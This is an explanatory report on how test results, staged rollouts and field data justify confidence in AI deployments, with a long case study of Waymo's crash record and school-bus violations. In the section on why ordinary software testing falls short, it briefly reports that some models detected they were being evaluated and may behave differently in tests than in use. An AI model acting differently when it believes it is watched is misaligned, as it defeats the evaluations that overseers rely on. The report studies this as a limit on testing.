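# Reliability evidence for AI systems before and during large-scale deployment

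## What justified confidence in an AI deployment means

Reliability evidence for an AI system consists of the test results, field records and monitoring data that people use to judge how often the system will fail in use. The system fails when it does not do what its owners or users require. Its failure rate is the share of uses in which a defined failure occurs, or the number of such failures per mile or per hour. The subject borrows from safety engineering, statistics and the running of large software services. Its practical purpose is to help an administrator, meaning whoever in an organisation is accountable for running an AI deployment and can start, widen, pause or withdraw it.

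A company might run an assistant that receives a million customer requests a day. The assistant uses a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, which the company rents from an outside supplier. When a new version is ready, the administrator can switch it on for everyone, give it to a few customers or hold it back, and can withdraw it later if it causes problems. If everyone gets the new version, a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000 will spoil a hundred answers a day. But if the new version fails less often than the old one, every day of delay leaves customers with the worse assistant.

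The test team reports 3,000 tests and no failures. The administrator needs to know how much justified confidence that result can support. Justified confidence is belief that a system will behave as claimed, held only as strongly as the evidence supports.

### From engineering standards to AI policy

The phrase "justified confidence" comes from the 15026 series of international standards on systems and software assurance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish the series jointly. The series' *Systems and software engineering* (2019) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and the current edition (2025) keeps this wording.

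ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that names a property, limits its value, limits the uncertainty about that value, and sets the period and conditions in which those limits apply. "The assistant is ready" does none of this. "Over the next thirty days, on requests from customers in Britain, fewer than one answer in 10,000 will misstate the refund terms" lacks only the limit on uncertainty, and is complete once the administrator adds how sure the company must be. A written argument that links such a claim to its evidence is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. Waymo has made a safety case for its driverless taxis.

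Under the standard, people should also demand stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. But the standard doesn't cover the assurance of services operated on an ongoing basis, such as an assistant that answers a million requests a day, or how to measure any particular property. The administrator can therefore take the definition from the standard but needs other sources for the measurements and for most of what happens after launch.

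The phrase "justified confidence" entered AI policy in 2021 through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence. The commission credited the 2019 standard in the first footnote of *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, and turned the definition into a question for the people deploying a system: "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" It gave no number, and no single number would suit every system, because the answer depends on the consequences of failure. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, asks whether 80 percent reliability is enough for a life-critical system, and how many customer-service mistakes a company will accept in return for a lower cost per interaction. The same test result could justify deployment in one of these cases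 and not in the other.

### Trust, reliability and average accuracy

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies report on how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests AI, contrasts justified confidence with the older idea of trust. According to the report, aircrews trust a new aircraft or updated flight software from the start because the Air Force's testers have earned that trust over seventy years. This kind of trust tends to be all or nothing. AI has no such track record, so the report proposes that users instead build confidence by degrees from direct evidence, a process that never ends.

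The people involved also need confidence in different things. Testers want to know whether a system meets their conditions for release. Users care more about how it behaves in the field and what happens when it degrades than about results from curated environments. Those who approve high-risk uses want to know how the system could fail and what the consequences would be.

The committee describes justified confidence inconsistently, first as certainty that rests on test evidence and then as how well a system can justify its own decisions. Only the first description fits the meaning in the standard. A model can explain a wrong answer fluently, and an administrator cannot tell from the explanation how often such answers occur.

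The committee endorsed a definition from David Tate, an analyst at the defence research institute IDA, under which a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Tate's notion of trustworthiness also requires that people dependably use the system correctly, so an assistant would fall short if customers routinely misread its correct answers. Feelings of trust are a poor guide to trustworthiness because, as NSCAI warned, people both over-trust and under-trust machines, depending on context.

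Reliability is a narrower concept. It is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. In 2023, the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) emphasized consistency, describing a reliable system as one that keeps meeting a well-defined set of requirements, even in new or changing environments. Reliability differs from average accuracy. Suppose the assistant answers 99.9 percent of requests correctly and its errors fall at random. A customer who asks 1,000 questions in a year then has only about a 37 percent chance of never meeting an error (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

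Errors are seldom random, though. Engineers call it a systematic failure when a system fails consistently under particular conditions. If the assistant gets every question in Welsh wrong, and customers send 1,000 of those a day, its average accuracy can still be 99.9 percent. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) reports a similar point about statistical guarantees, which Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made at a workshop on AI in the US Army. A method can be guaranteed to give a range of labels that includes the right one for 95 percent of people, yet never include it for a group that makes up less than 5 percent of the population. Roth said that calibrating the method separately for each group helps, but that the groups that matter often overlap. He presented an algorithm meant to maintain the guarantee within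 each of the overlapping groups.

Testers also need to define what they are testing. Customers use the served system, which is everything that produces the answer they get, including the model, its instructions, the tools it can call, the data it retrieves, and the underlying software and hardware. ISO/IEC/IEEE also count the personnel who operate and support a system as part of it. MLCommons focuses on responses and actions and sets aside the hardware and conventional software, reasoning that engineers already have ways to manage their reliability. That division suits a benchmark builder better than an administrator. A test of the model through the supplier's interface leaves out the company's own instructions and its database of refund terms, and a mistake in either gives the customer a wrong answer.

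### Why ordinary software testing falls short

To test ordinary software, an engineer gives a function an input, compares the output with the expected one, and repeats the test after every change. A program that calculates interest returns the same figure for the same deposit each time, so a pass today is good evidence of how it will behave tomorrow. Engineers don't test every input, and such software also fails in service, but its test results are much stronger evidence of later behavior than an AI system's are.

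The assistant's customers can type anything, so no test team can list every input in advance. Testers can only try to match the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions a system encounters in real use and how often each occurs. The National Academies committee said deployed models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data and to behave in ways nobody anticipated.

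An AI system can also give different answers to the same request. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count this among the main limits of testing before release, noting that a system's behaviour may differ subtly or vastly under identical input conditions. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, which is why researchers who test AI agents run each task many times. Rao, Keller and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in use.

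A grader, which can be a person, a program or an AI model, then has to decide whether each output counts as a failure. A program can check a refund deadline against a database but cannot judge whether a paragraph of advice would mislead a customer. People can judge that, but they are slow and disagree with each other. An AI model grades quickly but may share the blind spots of the model it grades. SCAI identified grading as a particular difficulty of generative systems, which have many possible outputs and are hard to evaluate automatically.

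Finally, a system that runs on a rented model can change without any action by the company using it. The supplier may replace the model, alter a safety filter or move the service to different hardware. A company knows when its own program has changed because its staff changed it, but it may learn of a change to a rented model from a notice or from complaints.

The Air Force's traditional test procedure fits these conditions poorly. Developmental tests check an aircraft against its technical specifications. Operational tests then check whether ordinary crews can carry out missions with it, and a failure sends it back to development. Testing ends once the aircraft has shown that it can perform all its intended missions. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence, which served well for most weapon systems, fails for AI because an AI model needs continual evaluation and retraining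 as conditions change. NSCAI's earlier call for an entirely new type of testing overstates the novelty. As Rao and colleagues point out, software engineers monitored live systems long before modern AI, and by 2008 they were settling on shared methods, though these cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

### The stages of evidence

Administrators deal with these difficulties by collecting evidence in stages, each closer to real use. They start with offline evaluation, which tests the system on stored or constructed inputs without affecting users. In a shadow run, the new version receives live inputs and engineers record its outputs, but users still get the old version's answers. A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the new version first, so that a serious fault affects fewer requests. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new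 version so that it can separate the effect of the change from other differences between users. Live monitoring continues for as long as the system runs and checks for problems such as drift, a change over time in the inputs, surroundings or system that makes earlier evidence less applicable. Rollback, which returns traffic to an earlier version, doesn't produce evidence, but a fast rollback limits the harm when the evidence was wrong.

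No stage replaces the others. A shadow run uses real inputs, but it breaks down in longer conversations because the customer's second message replies to the old version's answer, not the new one's. A canary release fixes this by letting customers interact with the new version, which also exposes them to its errors. If it takes 1 percent of the example's traffic, 10,000 requests a day go to a version nobody has yet seen in use. The National Academies committee supported a similar approach called "field to learn", in which a system goes to users after rigorous testing by a qualified team and is then improved from their feedback, with fresh tests for every update.

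Rao and colleagues define deployment as beginning as soon as a system is in partial working operation, so a canary release already needs monitoring. They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service), human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and found that validated methods, and even common terms, were still at an early stage.

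### What a clean test run proves

Surgeons ran into the administrator's problem before AI developers did. As keyhole surgery spread, some of them reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that an event absent from a finite series can still happen, and recommended a simple formula for how likely it might be. Hanley and Lippman-Hand had set out the formula, now known as the rule of three, in a 1983 paper titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

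The derivation is short. Let p be the true failure rate. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention stops believing in luck at 5 percent, so the highest rate still worth taking seriously is the one that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

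Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is close to 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for n above 30. Statisticians call the solution for p the 95 percent upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at that confidence level.

The company's 3,000 clean tests give a bound of about 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day on a million daily requests. The team would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day. The table also shows how long human graders would need, assuming for illustration that each answer takes one minute.

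| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 50,000 hours |

For rare failures, reliable grading is harder to obtain than inputs. Fifty thousand hours of grading is about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A shadow run on all traffic would collect three million inputs in three days, and a canary release at 1 percent of traffic would collect them in 300 days.

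The bound is the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out, rather than a forecast. An assistant with a bound of 1,000 failures a day may produce five, or none. The test often misses failure rates below the bound, and a version that fails 100 times a day would pass 3,000 tests without a failure about 74 percent of the time. The observed failure rate is zero after a clean run of either 300 or 3,000 tests, but the bound is ten times lower after 3,000. ISO/IEC/IEEE make the general point that less uncertainty about a value gives a better basis for a decision even when the estimate has not changed.

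If even one of the 3,000 tests fails, the same reasoning raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or nearly 1,600 failures a day. Bounds from clean runs are also hard to combine or compare. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is deliberately pessimistic and that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If the old version has passed 30,000 tests without a failure and the new one 3,000, the new version's bound is ten times higher only because it has been tested less.

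All of this assumes independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, the conditions given in O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business*. For an AI deployment, this means assuming that the tests are independent, the team draws them from the operational profile, the grader recognises every failure, and the system stays the same.

Independence fails when tests resemble each other. If the team wrote 300 questions and rephrased each of them ten ways, the 3,000 tests may carry little more information than 300, and the bound could be as high as 1 percent. Independence also fails when developers repair the faults that a set of tests exposed and then run the same set again. The clean result partly reflects those repairs, and only new tests can show whether the improvement extends to other cases.

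A test set that does not match the operational profile leaves part of the traffic without evidence. If 5 percent of real requests arrive at the end of long conversations and the team tested only opening questions, the 3,000 passes place no limit on failures in those 50,000 requests a day. Even a test set that matches the profile contains few examples of rare requests. If 2 percent of requests concern bereavement, about 60 of the 3,000 tests will too, and 60 passes are compatible with a failure in one such conversation out of twenty. The National Academies committee expected users to gain confidence for high-risk tasks from good performance on low-risk ones. The rule of three does not support that inference, because the low-risk tasks come from a different profile, though the committee may well be right about how people behave.

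When the grader is imperfect, the rule bounds only the rate of failures that the grader detects. If it detects only half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.2 percent, or 2,000 failures a day. Dividing the bound by the grader's detection rate corrects for this, but the team needs a set of known failures to measure that rate. Some kinds of failure may be missing from that set because nobody has yet thought of them as failures.

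The last assumption is that the system stays the same, which the administrator only partly controls. Three thousand passes are evidence only about the served system that produced them. If the supplier changes the model or the company rewrites its instructions, the count for the new system strictly starts again at zero. Repeating every test after every change is seldom practical when there are three million of them, so the administrator will usually argue that a change was too small to matter, and that claim also needs evidence.

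## Waymo's driverless taxis and what accident-free miles can prove

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs a taxi service with nobody behind the wheel. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It also publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same places. These records make it possible to compare the evidence Waymo could have had before launch with the evidence from its later driving.

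### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, when Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To find how many miles without a death would show, at 95 percent confidence, that a driverless fleet is no worse, they used the reasoning behind the rule of three, with miles in place of tests:

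n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. One death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

This would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so estimating their rates requires fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated the row for deaths in the table below, and their formulas also give the other two rows.

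| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Miles for an estimate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. The number of miles needed for a comparison also depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Under their significance test, a fleet with a true death rate 20 percent below the human one would need about five billion miles to show the difference, while a much safer fleet would need far fewer.

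Safety engineers had already faced the same problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered targets as low as one failure in a billion hours, which would take about 114,000 years to run on one test rig. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by writing several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli replied that the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, which nobody could establish at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

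*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. Suppose an observer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. On that reasoning, 275 million miles without a death would give only an even chance that the next 275 million will pass without one.

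### Adding evidence from before the drive

An engineer who has analysed a car's design and tested it in simulation already has some evidence of its reliability. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the miles driven, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate is. Nobody can honestly supply one for rare failures, and small differences in its tail can determine the result. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only one modest prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else.

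Suppose a company can defend a confidence θ that its cars' death rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that the rate is at most p, a less demanding figure. Many priors fit that one belief. The least favourable puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows, and all the rest just above p, where a fleet that fails the claim has its best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the company's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

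θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95 percent gives n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of it. A company that can justify a prior confidence θ of 90 percent needs about 76 million miles without a death. At 50 percent it needs 300 million, slightly more than in the RAND calculation, and at 10 percent it needs 524 million. Prior evidence can therefore save years of driving, but only if it is already strong. At 95 percent the formula requires no miles, so a company that overrates its own engineering could skip the test. The safety argument then depends mostly on the evidence for θ.

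### How Waymo widened its service

Before offering driverless service, Waymo tested its cars in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads with trained operators ready to take over. When an operator intervenes, developers can learn from the event by reconstructing what the car would otherwise have done and whether it would have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators. Waymo considered that enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often minor collisions happen, but severe collisions were too rare for such a comparison.

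Waymo then expanded city by city, generally carrying its own employees before it admitted the public. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, the public service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin in 2024. Waymo drove very few driverless miles in its first year in each city. In San Francisco, it drove about 70,000 in 2022. Human drivers there had 2.55 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, which works out to 0.18 expected crashes over 70,000 miles. A year without crashes would therefore have provided almost no evidence about whether the cars were safe enough to drive 13.5 million miles there in 2024.

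Waymo had to justify expansion with other evidence, which it sets out in its safety case. The main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo breaks this claim down by hazard, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new combination of software and hardware against them before release. The checks cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and how the company operates the fleet. Waymo says it uses crash statistics to check the release process afterwards, not to decide what is safe enough. Good results in existing cities support using the same process in the next one, but conditions differ between cities. The current ones have little snow, for example, so their miles don't test how well the process would prepare a car for a northern winter.

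Some pre-release evidence compares the car with a hypothetical good driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejected a comparison with drivers at their worst as too easy, but acknowledged that nobody had found a fully satisfactory set of measures. Waymo now uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about human mistakes, but a set of human crashes does not include the kinds that only a machine would cause.

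In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is also examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, including how well they keep to speed limits. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this, because the model places the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same speed.

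### The crash record against human drivers

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 percent of them to the police. It also weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. Finally, it counts the number of vehicles that crash rather than the number of crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they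 are.

Through June 2026 the comparison stood as follows. The counts in the last column come from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes, Waymo against expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 against 58 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 against 437 |
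| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 against 1,024 |

Three serious crashes is a small count, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the top of that interval, the true reduction would be at least about 85 percent, assuming the benchmark is accurate. The count may be missing some cases, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm that a crash was serious and marks it as unknown when it can't get the report in time.

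Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The team's follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and split the crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo, the largest reduction was at intersections, where there were 96 percent fewer vehicle-to-vehicle crashes with a reported injury (95 percent interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). No crash type had a significantly higher rate than for human drivers. The overall reduction in injury crashes has changed little between 7.1 million and 271.3 million miles,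 so the early figure is unlikely to have been luck.

### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo staff wrote these studies, and Waymo supplies the mileage. The company responds that its crash reports are public and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. An outside team, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), built a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS. They read the written account of every crash that operators of highly automated cars reported from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 distinct incidents, then dropped those that were not on public roads, were not crashes, or were not under automated control. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

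Sixty-four driverless Waymo crashes passed this filter, over about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with a known nonfatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The human average gives most weight to the places where people drive most, but Waymo does more of its driving in other places. Reweighting the IIHS city figures by Waymo's mileage lowers the overall reduction only from 68 to about 67 percent.

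The IIHS figures also show how much the benchmark matters. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used the whole urbanised area, made no correction for unreported crashes and did not weight the data towards the districts where Waymo drives. The Waymo rate differs too, at 0.67 across all cities in the company's figures and 0.28 in theirs, because they excluded minor incidents that a person would probably not have reported. These differences largely cancel out, and both analyses give a reduction in injury crashes of a little over 80 percent. The results differ more in San Francisco alone, where Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction and the IIHS rates give about 76 percent. For police-reportable crashes of every severity there, the IIHS reduction is only 35 percent. The analyses cover different periods,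 so the benchmark does not explain the whole gap. An administrator should still be more confident that Waymo's crash rate is lower than in the exact size of the reduction.

Results for smaller groups of crashes remain uncertain. Waymo reports 86 percent fewer crashes with injured cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted collisions of any severity with cyclists and found three. That rate is 1.19 times the rate for human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes over 50 million miles are too few to show whether cyclists are safer, and Waymo's later result is based on more data.

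Critics also object that the human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo replies that these people are on the road, so the average measures what its service would replace. Teoh and colleagues rightly say that comparisons with and without these drivers are both legitimate, but beating the average does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo cites insurance research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used a tougher benchmark of newer cars with better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92 percent fewer than all cars.

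Professional drivers are another natural comparison for a taxi company, but the data are poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised automated cars in San Francisco had about the same crash rate as Uber drivers. Both rates were lower than the estimates for human ride-hail drivers that two research groups gave in reports to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

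When a Waymo car drives empty, a crash has fewer people to hurt, so injuries fall even if the driving is no better. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS data, 31 happened with nobody on board. Of those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with occupants. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the drop in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

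A comparison that doesn't use mileage also doesn't depend on Waymo's own count of its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the mix of crash types for every company that reports them. It doesn't measure how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raised two limits that more calculation cannot remove. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, which it reports only in combination with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would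 be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about one time in three. The same rate predicts about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so a useful comparison may soon be possible.

Waymo's total also combines miles from many software releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles to assess each one. Researchers pool data on other safety technologies in the same way, even across manufacturers. The result is a fair measure of the service's past effect, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

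### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past. Some stopped first and then drove on, in one case while a student was crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports, and Waymo received 12 citations in under two months.

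According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. So while a taxi waited, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and move it on. The recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, 5 November. Waymo updated the fleet by 17 November. In December it formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, for which the only remedy was the update it had already sent out.

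The crash comparison could not have revealed this fault, because none of these incidents was reported as a collision. The rate of violations per school bus encounter would also have looked low. Waymo's chief safety officer said the cars met thousands of school buses a week. If that meant 2,000, the 32 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by late January 2026 would come to fewer than one per thousand encounters over twenty weeks. But most encounters probably do not involve a bus with its stop arm out, and the cameras covered only some of the buses. A useful rate would divide violations by the number of times a car had to wait for children to cross, which Waymo has not published.

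Comparing Waymo with human drivers would not have helped much either. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles passed it too, according to preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The law forbids passing a stopped school bus however many other drivers do it, and a school district has no reason to excuse Waymo's violations even if its cars commit them less often than human drivers do.

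The violations continued after the update. By late January Austin had documented 23, up from 19 when Waymo announced the recall, and Atlanta had nine. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off. Twelve citations in under two months is at least 1.5 a week, so if the update had done nothing, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance of two school weeks passing without a citation. Checking for new violations could therefore have shown early on whether the update worked, as long as somebody was reviewing the bus footage. The school districts did much of that reviewing.

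The January incident also had a different immediate cause. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Testing the driving software alone would not have caught that mistake, because the deployed system also includes the remote assistants.

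Later in 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fixed the fleet. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the incidents after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, so the regulator does not yet treat the original explanation as complete.

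Outsiders face other limits in monitoring the service. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash accounts by hand, many of them partly blacked out, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. They want operators to report mileage by month and location, and the regulator to keep crash records in a form that researchers can analyse immediately.

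### Relying less on the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks". They are concerned with harms that must be very rare, say no more than one in a million demands, and for critical systems the usual target is below one failure in a billion. Engineers of conventional systems therefore supplement testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the design works and what could go wrong. Developers produce machine learning systems by experiment on training examples, and nobody understands the resulting systems well enough to supplement testing in the same way.

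They propose building systems that stay safe even when the AI part fails. Simpler components, which engineers can analyse by conventional means, act as guards that check the AI's behaviour and override it. Several layers of these guards provide defence in depth. They place this approach at one end of a spectrum, with efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy through training and testing at the other. The main obstacle for cars, they acknowledge, is that a guard against collisions must detect other road users, which itself takes machine learning, so the guard needs guards of its own.

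Waymo's record supports the first half of the argument. Waymo obtained its strongest statistical evidence after tens of millions of driverless miles among the public, and the early miles in each city could not have justified opening there. The record does not refute Bloomfield and Rushby, because a low crash rate found afterwards does not show that anyone had sufficient grounds to predict it. But Waymo's low rate of injury crashes over hundreds of millions of miles does count against the stronger suspicion that a system built around opaque AI cannot perform well over that distance.

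Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a component failure from a system failure, in which parts that each work as specified interact badly. The school bus failures look like system failures, because a feature meant to keep traffic out of a bus's way was applied to a bus that everyone must wait for. Once the car had recognised a stopped school bus, a simple fixed rule could have helped by holding the car until the lights went off, overriding the rest of the software's decisions about blocking traffic. But the rule would still rely on AI to recognise the bus and read its lights. On 12 January the system's fallback was a person, who misread the lights.

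Waymo says its cars' collision-avoidance sensors and software kept working as the cars passed the buses. This is defence in depth, and it may be why no child was hurt, but the evidence is thin. Even if the 32 recorded violations were independent and typical, the lack of a collision among them would be compatible with a collision in about one passing in eleven.

The districts' request would require the least trust in the AI. To avoid taking rides near schools at pickup and drop-off times, a car needs only a clock and a map, and engineers can verify both by ordinary means. The restriction would cost Waymo business at busy hours and would not cover a bus on a field trip at noon, but nobody would have to estimate how often the software misreads a stop arm before relying on the restriction.

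## Testing AI agents by running the same task many times

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a database or a web browser, over several steps to complete a task. The customer-service assistant from the earlier example becomes an agent once it can issue refunds itself instead of only explaining the terms. A company can test an agent on the same task as often as it likes by restoring the database and repeating the customer's request, which helps show whether a success was dependable or lucky. Waymo can do this only in a simulator, because it can't put a car back into exactly the same traffic on a real road.

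### A simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the AI company Sierra, tests an agent as a customer service representative for a shop or an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

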